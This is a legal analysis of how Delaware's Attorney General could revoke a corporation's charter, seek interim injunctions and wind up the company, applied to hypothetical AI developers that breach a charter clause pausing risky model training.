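One other case from the period, *Satterthwaite v. Eastern Bankers Corp.* (1931), adds little. It is about two pages long, according to OpenJurist's *17 Del. Ch.* Marvel cited it on the form of the complaint and the Middletown opinion cited it on appointing a receiver, but neither relied on it for the meaning of abuse.

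No reported decision since 1958 appears to have resolved a contested case on the grounds in section 284. All the Delaware opinions come from the Court of Chancery, a trial court. The Delaware Supreme Court does not seem to have interpreted the grounds and would be free to adopt a different test on appeal.

The defendants were also unlike a modern AI company. They were clubs, a school charity and a campaigning association, and most were small. A judge might conclude that the old cases have little relevance to a business with thousands of employees, or could equally conclude that a large company's misconduct threatens the public more than a political club's late-night bar did. The case law does not support confident claims about what section 284 means for AI developers.

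### A worked example: a charter that forbids risky training

Suppose a Delaware AI developer's charter contains a pause clause: "The corporation shall not continue training any model that its own evaluations place above risk level R." The developer's evaluations put a new model above that level. The directors know this and let training continue for three months. They do not release the model, nobody is hurt, and no statute prohibits what they did.

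Suppose too that the charter still contains the pause clause. A Delaware corporation can normally amend its charter with the approval of its directors and stockholders, and if the developer had removed the clause first, it would not have violated it. Unless the charter makes amendment harder, a pause clause restrains a company only as long as its directors and stockholders choose to keep it.

Nonuse is irrelevant here, since the developer is using its powers vigorously. The Attorney General would have to prove abuse or misuse.

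To decide whether the developer exceeded or abused its powers, the Attorney General would start with the charter. Delaware lets founders limit a corporation's powers there, and section 124 of the corporation law allows the Attorney General to raise a lack of corporate power in a suit to dissolve the company. A charter is also a contract with the State, a point the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on in the U.S. Realty case. A pause clause in a corporation's charter is very likely part of "the law of its being".

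The developer would answer that the clause tells directors how to run the business and takes no power away from the corporation, which exists to train models. It would add that if the directors disobeyed an internal rule, the stockholders can sue them. It could also cite *McBride v. Murphy*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery distinguished acts that a corporation has no power to perform from breaches of a limit on a power it does have. The State may seek forfeiture for such breaches too, but the State had imposed the limits discussed in that case, whereas the founders wrote this one without any official asking for it.

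The Attorney General probably has the stronger argument. The clause is worded "shall not", the breach is plain from the developer's own figures, and the clause protects outsiders far more than stockholders. Her case would be much weaker if the clause applied only when the board "determines in good faith" that a model is too risky, because she would have to challenge the board's judgment.

**Did that threaten or harm the public?** Under *North River*, a tendency to injure the public is enough. The Attorney General could point out that the developer itself chose level R as the point where training became too dangerous, so she would not need to prove the risk from scratch. The developer would respond that an unreleased model has injured nobody, that forecasts of catastrophe are speculative, and that a competitor without such a clause could lawfully have done the same training.

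Finch's opinion contains an answer to the point about competitors. The sugar company's side had argued that one rich man could lawfully have bought all the refineries. Finch replied that the State may tolerate something in an individual without having to create corporations that do it. But the analogy is imperfect, because Delaware charters AI developers without pause clauses and lets them train whatever the general law allows. The developer could fairly ask why its training is a public menace when an identical training run by another Delaware corporation is not. This is probably the hardest question for the Attorney General, and her answer would have to rest on evidence about the particular model.

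Under *Decimo Club*, the Attorney General would argue that the breach was central to the company's conduct, because the court should look at what the company does in practice. If it presents itself as a cautious developer but ignores the clause whenever following it would cost money, its caution is a pretense and its principal aim is unrestricted training. The Middletown opinion supports her as well. If the charter also names safe development as the corporation's purpose, a training run that defeats this purpose could be a misuse of a power the company undoubtedly has, much like the sale of the school's land.

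The developer would reply that Decimo Club had taken advantages that the legislature reserved for nonprofits. A pause clause brings no comparable legal advantages. The club's profit-making was also permanent and built into its structure, whereas the developer broke its rule once and could stop the run immediately. This reply seems strong for a single three-month breach but would be much less convincing after a third or fourth.

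**Is there fraud, immorality or lawbreaking?** The developer's case is strongest on this question. The developer in the example broke no statute, so Seitz's remark about serious crimes does not help the Attorney General, and one training run is hardly a "sustained course" of conduct. Marvel declined to act even against an organization that had exceeded its charter and encouraged parents to break the law. The Attorney General could reply that Marvel was describing what courts generally do, that he was ruling on an interim order, and that the Illinois medical college lost its charter without a finding of crime.

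But if the developer told investors or the public that it was respecting the clause while its directors knew it was not, the Attorney General could allege fraud, which is on Marvel's list.

The Attorney General would have less success claiming that the founders obtained the charter by fraud because they never meant to obey the pause clause. Fraud in obtaining a charter is a separate ground for cancellation, which the State used against U.S. Realty in 1926. A man named Glasgow had signed that company's certificate with three invented names, and the court found that this deception led the Secretary of State to accept it. A false promise about safety would not have that effect, because the Secretary of State does not consider a pause clause when deciding whether to accept a charter.

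On these facts, the developer would probably keep its charter. The breach happened only once and injured nobody, and to revoke the charter the judge would have to end a working company based on a few provisional remarks from the 1940s and 1950s. Repeated breaches, concealed evaluations or the release of the model would each considerably improve the Attorney General's chances. Founders who want a court to give weight to a pause clause could state in the charter that the clause limits the corporation's powers and exists to protect the public.

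## Injunctions while a revocation case is pending

A contested revocation case could take many months, and the company keeps its charter and all its powers until the court rules. An Attorney General who expects serious damage in the meantime can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party until the judge decides the case. With an AI developer, this interim stage may matter more than the final judgment, because the developer can finish a training run or release a model long before trial. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies.

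### Where the power comes from

Section 283 of Delaware's current corporation law gives the Court of Chancery jurisdiction over any application under the subchapter on dissolution, and allows it to "issue injunctions therein as justice and equity shall require". Section 284, which covers revocation, is in the same subchapter, so the court can issue injunctions in a revocation suit.

In opinions from the 1950s, "section 283" means the revocation provision. The legislature moved that provision to section 284 in the 1980s, in the same act that added the present section 283. The judges in the two leading cases therefore had to decide without today's wording whether they could restrain a company before trial.

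Section 283 sets almost no limit on the kind of order a judge may make. It covers "orders and decrees" as well as injunctions, so a judge could presumably require a company to notify the Attorney General before releasing a model. But the section provides only that the court "may" act, and it contains no test for when justice and equity call for an injunction. Under the Court of Chancery's general test for preliminary injunctions, the applicant must show a reasonable probability of winning at trial and a threat of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the damage from refusing the order against the damage from granting it.

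### Young: a request to stop everything

In September 1954 the high school in Milford, Delaware, admitted eleven Black students, a few months after the US Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Protests closed the school on September 20. On September 26, the day before it reopened, Bryant Bowles, president of the National Association for the Advancement of White People, addressed a meeting at a nearby airfield. Only about a third of the students attended over the next three days. According to Southern School News' *Delaware* (1954), the boycott spread to neighboring districts, and a new school board then removed the Black students.

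Attorney General Young moved to revoke the association's charter on October 8, according to *The Dangerous Demagogue* (2024), a reader's commentary in the Cape Gazette. He accused the association of stirring up racial hatred, intimidating school boards, holding meetings likely to cause a riot, and encouraging parents to break the school attendance law.

Young also asked for an interim order barring the association from using any of its corporate powers, including collecting dues, accepting gifts, spending money, or carrying on any activity in its own name. Vice Chancellor Marvel objected that he could grant this only by concluding that the association had no real defense, although it had denied the charges and there had been no trial. He said the order would leave the association in "suspended animation" and deprive it of its privileges as completely "as would a death sentence after final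 hearing".

Marvel did not need to go further, but he also considered whether the evidence justified any order. Although he found that the association had helped bring about breaches of the attendance law and had exceeded its charter powers, he saw no imminent threat of further lawbreaking. The association's publications did not appear to violate a statute, and no evidence supported the charge that it was about to cause a riot. He concluded that the State did not face irreparable injury that required "any preliminary injunctive relief". The word "any" suggests that he would also have refused a narrower request.

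Marvel treated the boycott as over because it had achieved its objective. This reasoning is open to criticism because the association escaped an injunction partly by having already done what the State wanted to prevent. The association might also have tried a second boycott, a possibility Marvel did not discuss. The Delaware Supreme Court was due to hear the removed students' case in December, and the mayor of Wilmington had promised to have Bowles arrested if he attempted a boycott there.

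Sympathy for the association does not explain the result, because Marvel had ordered the Milford school to readmit the students in a separate case a few weeks earlier. Southern School News reported that order and its suspension by the Delaware Supreme Court.

#### The free-speech concern

Young accepted that the association's officers had rights of free speech and peaceful assembly as individuals, but argued that the corporation should not be able to shield its members from personal liability. Marvel replied that stopping a corporation's social and political activities may also suppress people's liberties when those activities break no criminal libel law and create no "clear and present danger". Courts at the time used that test to decide when the government could punish speech.

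A case in Alabama soon showed how much damage a broad interim order can do. In 1956 the state's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organization whose name the Delaware group had imitated. The same day, without hearing from the NAACP, a court barred it from conducting any business in Alabama or even taking the steps needed to register there. An Alabama court later made the ban permanent. It lasted until 1964, when the dispute reached the US Supreme Court for the fourth time and the Court reversed the ban.

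Justice Harlan's 1964 opinion in *NAACP v. Alabama* addressed the charge that the NAACP had supported a boycott of Montgomery's segregated buses. Harlan doubted that the boycott was illegal. He held that even if it was, the state could not use it to permanently deny people the right to associate and advance their ideas by lawful means. The ruling was about a final order against an out-of-state corporation, so it does not settle what a Delaware court may do before trial, but it makes a judge less likely to silence a campaigning group based on affidavits.

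An AI developer has a weaker claim to this protection because most of its business is selling a service, though it could argue that publishing a model or a research paper is speech. An order to stop all activity would strengthen the constitutional objection considerably, because it would also prevent the developer from publishing research or commenting on proposed laws.

#### How the case ended

Marvel refused to dismiss the suit, so the State could still have taken it to trial. No published opinion records a final decision, and it is unclear whether the association ever lost its charter.

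The December 1954 *Delaware* report in Southern School News says that J. Donald Craven was elected Attorney General on November 2, six days before Marvel's ruling, and was to succeed Young in January. An FBI summary, *national assoc advance white people*, says that a deputy attorney general "took action to revoke" the charter in September 1955. This may refer to a further step under Craven, or the FBI may have the wrong year for Young's suit.

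The association still existed at the start of 1956. Southern School News' *Delaware Political Parties Face Stand on School Question* (1956) called it "very quiet" and said Bowles was reportedly in California. The State also lost its criminal case against Bowles for conspiring to violate the attendance laws. Time reported that he appealed his conviction and a jury acquitted him after 15 minutes.

### The Fifth Ward club: a request to stop illegal sales

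Craven brought his own revocation case in 1958, against the Fifth Ward Republican Club in Wilmington. He sought to end the club's existence, but in the interim he asked the Delaware Court of Chancery only to stop it "from selling alcoholic beverages at a time when such sale is illegal". Chancellor Seitz granted the request, emphasizing how little it covered.

The State's evidence was weak at first. When the club's lawyer questioned Craven under oath, it became clear that he had no personal knowledge of any illegal sales, so his sworn complaint could not support an injunction by itself. The case then depended on affidavits from other people and on the testimony of the club's president, Stephen Smith:

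- Smith had the four convictions in seven years and the pending charge already mentioned, as well as one acquittal.
- The State's lawyers asked Smith about sales during several months of 1958. He refused to answer because his answers might incriminate him.
- Witnesses had seen people, some of them drunk, leave the club after midnight and on Sundays.
- Smith's own testimony supplied the evidence that the club neglected its chartered purposes.

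None of this evidence would have been enough on its own. Seitz said he would not have granted an injunction on the four convictions, since none was recent. The witnesses' testimony did not prove much either, because members could legally drink at a private club after hours, provided nobody sold them the alcohol during those hours.

Smith's refusal to answer made a large difference. He may have had a right to protect himself, but the club was the defendant, and its president had left the central accusation unanswered. The club's affidavits did not mention alcohol sales either. From the evidence as a whole, Seitz inferred that the club had been making illegal sales "with some regularity" until at least the recent past.

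The club objected that the Attorney General should prosecute crimes in the criminal courts. Seitz agreed that the Court of Chancery does not generally enforce criminal law. But the legislature had given the court the power to revoke a charter for abuse, which in his view could include crimes like these. It seemed to follow that the court also had an "ancillary discretionary power" to prevent such abuses by injunction before final judgment. The power is "ancillary" because it supports the power to revoke.

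The club also warned that Attorneys General would bring ordinary criminal cases to Chancery. Seitz answered that a court must decide cases according to law, whatever the effect on its workload. He added that his ruling covered a narrow situation and that the court had ample power to deal with any misuse of the procedure.

Under Seitz's reasoning, an Attorney General who wants this kind of injunction has to bring a real revocation suit, because the power to restrain depends on it. She does not have to prove at the interim stage that the company will lose its charter, since Seitz acted without finally deciding whether the club had misused its charter.

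The final order barred alcohol sales at one address, 617 Shipley Street, on Sundays, on holidays, and between midnight and 9 a.m. on other days. The club could stay open, collect dues and support candidates. When Seitz weighed the two sides' interests, he counted it in the State's favor that the order would stop only illegal activity.

### What separates the two rulings

Seitz did not cite Marvel's decision, so any rule that covers both cases is an inference from what the judges did. The two decisions suggest that a court will restrain a corporation before trial if the order is limited to particular conduct that is probably illegal and is either still going on or about to happen.

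The requests differed most obviously in breadth, but that cannot explain the whole result. If Young had asked only for an order against urging parents to keep their children at home, Marvel would probably still have refused, because he thought that threat had passed. The association, like the club, had taken part in breaking the law, but on Marvel's reading of the evidence it had stopped. The political character of its activities also made him more cautious, though two cases are too few to show how much this affected his decision.

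It is also uncertain how much harm the State must prove. Marvel required a threat of irreparable injury. Seitz made no express finding on the point and observed only that the control of liquor was "of real public concern". An Attorney General could cite Seitz's ruling to argue that continuing illegality is harm enough. A company would cite Marvel's, which is consistent with the general test for preliminary injunctions. The Attorney General's argument is plausible if a statute already forbids the conduct, but otherwise a judge would almost certainly want separate proof of harm.

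### Two draft requests against an AI developer

Consider again the developer whose charter forbids it to continue training any model that its own evaluations place above risk level R. Its new model, Model X, has passed that level, and training continues. Suppose this time that the Attorney General finds out during the run and learns that the company plans to release Model X in a month. She files a revocation suit and has to choose between two interim requests:

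- A suspension order: "Until final judgment, the company shall not train, operate or sell any AI model, or otherwise conduct business."
- A Model X order: "Until final judgment, the company shall not continue training Model X, or release it or any model built from it outside the company."

The suspension order would almost certainly fail. Section 283 is broad enough to permit it, but a judge would object, as Marvel did, that it imposes the final penalty before the trial. The order would cut off customers who rely on the company's other models, although the breach involves only one. If those customers and the company's researchers left during the case, winning at trial would do the company little good. The order might also increase the danger to the public by stopping staff from monitoring existing models for misuse. A judge might accept such an order against a company with no lawful business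 worth preserving, but Craven did not ask to close the Fifth Ward club, even though he called it a sham.

The Model X order avoids this objection because the rest of the business can continue. It would still need careful drafting, because a training run is harder to check from outside than the club's compliance with its injunction, which anyone with a watch could check. The developer could resume training from a saved copy under another name, or describe further training as testing. The words "any model built from it" help, and the court could also require regular sworn reports from the company or appoint a technical expert to monitor compliance.

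#### What the State would struggle to prove

The biggest problem is that no statute in this example forbids training or releasing Model X. The club had no right to sell alcohol after midnight, so the injunction did not deprive it of any legal right. Here, the Attorney General would have to rely on the charter, and Marvel refused an injunction even though he thought the association had exceeded its charter powers. She would be in a much stronger position if a statute prohibited the release or if she could prove fraud.

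Harm is easier to show from releasing Model X than from training it. If the company intends to publish the weights, the Attorney General can argue that the harm would be irreparable because no later judgment could undo the release. She would still need evidence that the model could cause serious injury in the wrong hands, and the company's own evaluations would be her best source. While the model stays inside the company, she would have to argue that someone might steal it or that the company's internal use of it was dangerous. A judge could easily find either argument speculative without test results pointing to a specific danger.

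The charter clause forbids the training but does not mention a release. The Attorney General's evidence of a breach therefore supports the part of the order that stops the training, while her evidence of harm mostly supports the part that stops the release. She could try to connect the two by arguing that the release would complete the breach, since the company would be distributing a model it had no authority to finish. That argument seems reasonable, but no Delaware precedent supports it.

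The Attorney General might also have trouble getting the facts. Most outsiders do not know which models a company is training or how they scored on its evaluations. Like Craven at first, she would be complaining about events she had not witnessed, and she would need documents or an affidavit from an employee. If the company's executives refused to say whether Model X had passed level R, the court could hold their silence against the company, as Seitz did with Smith's. A large developer would probably avoid this by filing detailed statements from its own researchers, and the judge would then have to choose between experts without a full trial.

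The Attorney General would have little trouble proving a current threat if she acted in time, since the run is under way and the release is a month off. Once the company had published the weights, it could cite *Young* and argue that there was nothing left to restrain. If it instead offered Model X through its own servers, each day of service would be a new act that a court could stop, much like the club's repeated sales.

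Finally, the judge would have to compare the harm to each side. In a delay of several months, the developer could lose customers and its lead over competitors, and the order would not compensate it for those losses if it later won the case. This would count heavily against an injunction while the legality of the training remained in dispute.

The Attorney General probably could not get an order to stop the training based on the charter breach alone. A court is more likely to order a delay of the release, especially if the company plans to publish the weights and its own tests show a serious danger. A judge unwilling to go that far could use section 283 to require a few weeks' notice before any release, which would be a small burden on the company and give the Attorney General time to return to court.

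### Injunctions without a revocation claim

Under section 124(3) of the corporation law, the Attorney General can raise a corporation's lack of power in a suit "to enjoin the corporation from the transaction of unauthorized business" instead of suing to dissolve it. Her claim would rest on the lack of power that did not persuade Marvel. But the company must actually lack the power to do what it is doing, and most charters allow any lawful business, so section 124(3) is of little use against an ordinary AI developer. Against the developer in the example, the case would depend on whether the pause clause limits the corporation's powers or merely instructs its directors. To get an order before trial, the Attorney General would also have to satisfy the general test for a preliminary injunction.

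Public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, is a separate basis for an injunction. Seitz treated it as an additional reason to restrain the Fifth Ward club, even though the neighbors had not complained.

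## What a revocation decree does to the company

If the Attorney General wins a revocation case, the corporation loses its right to do business, but its property, debts and unfinished lawsuits remain, and someone has to deal with them. An AI developer's property includes its models, so a decree's effect on safety depends heavily on the orders the court issues with it.

### Filing the decree and putting someone in charge

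Section 285 of the Delaware Code requires the court's clerk, the Register in Chancery, to file the decree with the Secretary of State "forthwith." The Secretary of State then notes it on the company's charter and in the index of corporations, where banks and customers can find it. The section sets no waiting period, so a company that appeals would have to ask a court to suspend the decree during the appeal.

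Section 284(b) lets the court wind up the company "by appointment of trustees, receivers or otherwise" and make "just and equitable" orders about the company's affairs and assets and the rights of its stockholders and creditors. A receiver is a person whom a court puts in charge of someone else's property. In section 279, the general provision on dissolved corporations, the trustees are the company's own directors, while a receiver can be an outsider. Section 284(b) does not make this distinction, but an Attorney General who has just proved that the directors abused the franchise would presumably ask for an outsider.

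The court may appoint someone but does not have to. If it appoints nobody, section 279 allows any creditor, stockholder or director, or anyone else who shows good cause, to apply for a receiver. *In re ADM Trade Resources, Inc* (David, 2023) dealt with such an application from the plaintiff in another lawsuit.

A receiver has considerable freedom. According to the law firm Morris James, the Court of Chancery reviews some of a receiver's decisions afresh but defers more to others, and it has deferred to a liquidating trustee on the sale of an LLC.

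### Whether the three-year continuation applies

Under section 278, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court directs. During that time it can bring and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what is left, but it cannot carry on the business it was organized to conduct. A lawsuit that starts before the three years are up can continue until it is finished.

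It is unclear whether a corporation gets this period when a court revokes its charter. Section 278 applies to corporations that "expire by their own limitation or are otherwise dissolved" and does not mention revocation. Section 285 refers to a corporation that is "dissolved or its charter forfeited", which suggests the legislature thought of dissolution and forfeiture as different events.

Section 278 probably does apply, because its phrase "otherwise dissolved" is broad and section 284 is in the same subchapter, which deals with dissolution and winding up. If it did not, the company would cease to exist on the day of the decree, and people it had injured might have nobody to sue. A company that abused its powers could then escape claims that an honest company would still have to meet after closing.

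The uncertainty matters less because section 284(b) allows the judge to appoint a receiver, who can handle lawsuits and pay claims without relying on section 278. A careful Attorney General would still ask the court to state in the decree that the corporation continues for these purposes.

### Who gets the money

After revocation, the company's assets go first to its creditors and then to its stockholders, not to the State, under sections 280 and 281. The company or its receiver can issue a notice requiring creditors to submit claims by a deadline at least 60 days away. If the company has assets of $10 million or more, the notice must also appear in a national daily newspaper.

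The court can require the company to set money aside for claims that nobody has made yet but that are likely to arise within five years, and it can extend that period to ten. For an AI developer, this reserve could be large and very hard to estimate. If thieves had copied a model's weights, for example, the court might have to guess how much damage others would do with them over several years.

Once the stockholders have their money, section 282 limits what later claimants can recover from them to the amount they received. The owners of a solvent company could therefore come out of a revocation with most of their investment, depending on what price its assets fetch. (Different rules protect the assets of a charity.)

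### Why the company cannot come back

A company that loses its charter over unpaid tax can revive it, but section 312 does not allow revival after a revocation under section 284. The Delaware Code's *Revocation of voluntary dissolution; restoration of expired certificate of incorporation* (section 311) lets a corporation undo its dissolution within three years, but only if it chose to dissolve or reached an end date in its charter. After a decree under section 284, the company's remaining option is to have a court reverse or set aside the decree.

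### Backpage

The best-known modern case relied on the Attorney General's newer power over LLCs. The legislature passed the bill creating that power in June 2018, unanimously according to WHYY's *Delaware attorney general will seek to dissolve Backpage.com*, and the governor signed it on July 23. The law lets the Court of Chancery cancel an LLC's certificate of formation, the document that creates it. Under the Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2021), the court can also appoint trustees or receivers and wind the LLC up.

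Backpage was a classified advertising website that made nearly all its money from "adult services" ads. In April 2018, the federal government seized the site and its assets and indicted its chief officers, according to CSE Institute's *Delaware's Attorney General Sues Under New Law to Shut Down LLCs* (2018). The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty. But the company renewed its Delaware registration on June 28 and kept its "good standing" by paying a $300 annual tax, according to the Associated Press (2018). Advocacy groups protested, and in August Attorney General Matt Denn announced that he would use the new law.

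Denn filed his complaint on November 19, 2018, against Backpage.com, LLC and the related companies Website Technologies, Posting Solutions and Amstel River Holdings. He relied mainly on their guilty pleas. Jennings succeeded him in January, and on June 11, 2019, the court entered a consent judgment, whose terms both sides had negotiated.

The judgment postponed cancellation of the four companies' certificates until 31 days after the end of the federal criminal cases. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the federal prosecutor in Arizona had asked for the delay so that those cases and related claims by third parties could finish first. A company is presumably easier to prosecute and collect money from while it still exists.

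Federal agents had closed Backpage 14 months before the Delaware judgment. Because the company had also agreed to forfeit its assets to the United States, Delaware did not need to find a buyer for the business or pay its creditors. The case therefore offers almost no guidance on how to wind up a working company.

#### The "forever denied" sentence

People often quote a sentence from the case saying that the companies "must be forever denied the rights and privileges" of Delaware LLCs. The sentence is one side's argument. WHYY's *Delaware AG Matt Denn files complaint against Backpage.com* quotes it from Denn's complaint. The teaching note in the H2O casebook cites it as if it were a court decision dated November 2018, but no court had ruled by then.

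The Delaware Attorney General's office used the sentence again the next year, with small changes, in its *Verified Complaint* (2019) against four companies with alleged links to drug money. It seems to be the office's standard wording. It describes only the entities and includes no request that the court bar their owners from forming new ones.

### Later cancellations

That complaint was one of six that Jennings filed on September 19, 2019, against a total of 15 entities (Delaware Department of Justice, *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations*, 2019). Eleven were LLCs and four were corporations, so some of the claims rested on section 284 itself.

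| Entities | Type | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies of Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer | 2 LLCs | Agreed judgment, October 2020 |
| Companies of Paul Manafort, who had chaired Trump's 2016 campaign, and Richard Gates | 4 LLCs, 2 corporations | Default judgment, October 2020 |
| Companies with links to Goldpharma, an illegal online pharmacy | 2 LLCs, 1 corporation | Canceled after a later hearing |
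| Oyster Investments and 200G PSA | 2 LLCs | Cancellation to follow the sale of their assets |
| Agusta Grand I and Masters International | 1 LLC, 1 corporation | Unclear |

The State has ended at least eight LLCs and three corporations in this way since the Backpage judgment. No defendant in these cases seems to have seriously disputed what counts as abuse. Cohen cooperated, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ secures Cohen LLC revocations* (2020). Manafort and Gates never answered the complaint, although they had more than 13 months.

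The entities were shells that the State linked to crimes or federal sanctions, and several had already lost their legal standing. One of the Manafort corporations had been void since 2014 because it had not paid its franchise tax or filed its reports, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ secures Manafort and Gates-connected entity dissolutions* (2020). Revoking a void charter prevents the owners from reviving the company.

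The two LLCs that still had assets are more relevant to a working company. WGMD's *DOJ's Fraud Division Secure Revocations Against Cartel & Trafficking-linked Business Entities* reports that Oyster Investments owned beachfront properties in Florida worth between $1 million and $1.5 million, and that 200G PSA owned a private airplane. The State canceled the empty companies first and left these two in existence until their property was sold and the proceeds distributed. A court would probably want to follow a similar order with an AI developer, whose assets would take much longer to sell.

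In a private lawsuit in 2023, the Court of Chancery dissolved DNARx, a medical research start-up, because it had lied, destroyed evidence and ignored numerous court orders. A receiver was to oversee the liquidation, according to Morris James' *Chancery Orders LLC's Dissolution as Sanction*. DNARx was an LLC and the Attorney General did not bring the case, but the case suggests that a developer that defied an injunction would greatly increase its risk of dissolution.

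### What revocation leaves untouched

A decree against one company does not end its subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons. The parent's shares in them become property for the receiver to manage or sell. To end several companies in a group, the Attorney General has to make a case against each, as she did in the 2019 complaint, which has a separate count for every entity. If the OpenAI nonprofit's charter were revoked, for example, the PBC, which trains the models, would stay in business. A receiver would control the nonprofit's stake in it, at least for a time, and the PBC would lose the parent whose job is to keep it to its mission.

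A revocation decree does not automatically end the company's contracts. The company still owes what it promised, and the other party can claim against its assets if it fails to perform. Many commercial contracts let one party terminate when the other begins to wind up, so some business partners would probably leave quickly.

The staff can work elsewhere. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a research team in San Francisco could move to another developer within days, taking its knowledge of how to build the models.

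The owners are also free to form another corporation, in Delaware or another state. Section 284 does not bar stockholders, directors or founders from doing so, and the Secretary of State does not ask new founders about their past conduct. A judge might try to stop them under the "just and equitable" clause, but that clause covers the old company's affairs and assets, and its stockholders' rights in relation to that company. The judge would have to read it broadly to ban them from starting a new one.

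If its owners expected a decree, the developer could sell its models to a new company before the trial, unless an interim order prevented the sale. Section 271 lets a corporation sell all its assets with the approval of its board and the holders of a majority of its voting stock.

### Winding up an AI developer

Suppose the developer has repeatedly broken the pause clause in its charter, and the court revokes the charter and appoints a receiver. Model X, which exceeded risk level R, is partly trained. The developer also sells access to several older models.

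The company would have to stop training Model X. Developing a new model is part of the business for which the company was organized, and section 278 does not allow a dissolved corporation to continue that business. An argument that finishing the model would raise its sale price should fail, because the training was the abuse that led to the decree.

The older models are harder to deal with. Selling access to them is also the company's business, but section 278 provides for closing a business "gradually", and section 284(b) allows the court to "administer" the company's affairs as well as wind them up. A judge would probably let the service run for some weeks or months so that customers could move to other services and the business would keep its value. During that time the receiver would need enough staff to watch for misuse, while many of them would be looking for other jobs.

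#### Chips and cloud contracts

The receiver would sell any chips the developer owns, since they are ordinary property. The likely buyers are other AI developers and the cloud companies that rent computing power to them. Chips the developer rents would go back to the provider, which could rent them to someone else. Revocation would therefore move the computing power to other companies without reducing the amount available for training.

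A cloud contract could be more of a liability than an asset. If the developer had promised to buy a minimum amount of computing for several years, the provider could claim for the unpaid part and might become one of the largest creditors. The receiver could try to transfer the contract to a buyer, but would often need the provider's consent.

#### The weights

Model weights can be extremely valuable, but they lose value quickly as competitors release better models, which would push the receiver toward a fast sale. They are also files that anyone with access can copy, so a departing employee could take the company's main asset unnoticed. The receiver would need to restrict access on the first day and keep paying the security team. Otherwise, the decree could increase the chance that a dangerous model leaks.

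Because weights can be copied, unlike a building or an airplane, the receiver could also license them to several companies. A large stockholder might ask for a copy instead of money, and there is some precedent for distributing property directly. In a 2021 case that Morris James describes, a receiver decided to give an LLC's assets to one of its two owners instead of selling them.

### Selling the weights to a rival

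Nothing in sections 278 to 285 prevents a receiver from selling the weights to a competitor. A receiver is supposed to raise money for creditors and stockholders, and a competitor may well offer the most. Antitrust law and export controls would apply as they do to any sale, but a domestic buyer without a pause clause in its charter could lawfully buy Model X and resume training the next day. The former directors could also set up a company and bid. In either case, the State's successful lawsuit would leave the model with an owner under fewer restrictions than before.

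To avoid this, the Attorney General would have to ask for conditions on the sale. For example, the order approving the sale might read: "The buyer shall not continue training Model X, publish its weights or transfer them to anyone else without the Court's permission."

The court very likely has the power to make such an order. Section 284(b) covers orders about the company's "assets", and section 283 adds the power to issue injunctions. A bidder who disliked the terms could choose not to bid, and one who accepted them could agree to answer to the Court of Chancery for any breach. It would also be strange for a judge to revoke a company's charter for training a dangerous model and then help someone else finish training it.

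Creditors and stockholders would object that the condition lowers the price. Their objection has some force, because section 284(b) requires the court to make orders that are just and equitable respecting their rights too. If the company could still pay all its debts, the loss would fall on stockholders, and a judge might have little sympathy for those who had profited from the breaches. If the company could not, the condition would take money from suppliers and injured customers who had done nothing wrong.

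A judge would also worry about how long the court must supervise the buyer. The court could manage a ban on further training until an outside expert has tested Model X, but a general duty to develop AI safely, with no end date, would turn the court into a regulator. The receiver could avoid this problem by leaving Model X out of the sale, or the court could order its deletion. Deletion would be the surest protection but the hardest to justify to the owners, because it would destroy the model's value.

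The Court of Chancery has attached conditions to the end of a receivership before. In an opinion on the Delaware Courts website, a judge wrote that a receiver had rescued a defunct corporation's finances and asked the court to let it operate again. The court agreed, provided that the company regained good standing, brought its securities filings up to date and held a stockholders' meeting to elect a board. These were modest corporate formalities, and rules about training an AI model would go much further. The judge also wrote that the process "went off the rails" and stressed that courts need truthful information. Getting truthful information would be a concern with an AI developer, because few receivers could check for themselves what its staff told them about a model.

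#### The Character.AI sale

A federal bankruptcy case in Delaware shows how hard it can be to add conditions late. After Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, it offered its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations for sale or license. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions to protect users' data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company's 48-page draft sale contract contained none of them and asks whether the judge's order approving the sale could supply them instead.

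The group later grew to 41 states, including Delaware, plus the District of Columbia, but the auction went ahead. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening bid of $10 million came from a company formed one day earlier and placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won with an offer of $24.7 million in cash for the platform, the models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). As of early December 2026, the sale faced a court hearing, so the states could still obtain some of their conditions.

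In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the judge should pause the sale of the models as well as the data until it was clear how the company had built the models. If the company had trained them on conversations it had no right to collect, Jones reasoned, it might have no right to sell the models. A receiver in a revocation case could face the same question about any model whose training data was in dispute.

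The Attorney General would be in a stronger position in a revocation case. As a plaintiff who had already proved an abuse, she could propose the conditions as part of the decree, before any bidder had named a price. But a developer short of money might file for bankruptcy first. A federal judge would then control the sale, and the Attorney General would again be one of the objectors.

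## What the Attorney General can do about a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and the OpenAI PBC are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form Delaware has offered since 2013. Directors of a PBC must consider more than profit, but the PBC rules let only stockholders enforce that duty and give the Attorney General no role. If she believes a PBC has abandoned its stated benefit, she must use the powers she has over every corporation, including charter revocation under section 284.

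### What the statute requires

The special rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the corporation law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC's charter must identify it as one in the heading and name at least one specific public benefit. The law defines a benefit very broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. A charter could promise clean water for one town or the improvement of humanity, and no official reviews the choice.

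Section 365 requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the named benefit. It does not weight or rank the three. A decision satisfies the directors' duties to the company and its stockholders if it is "both informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

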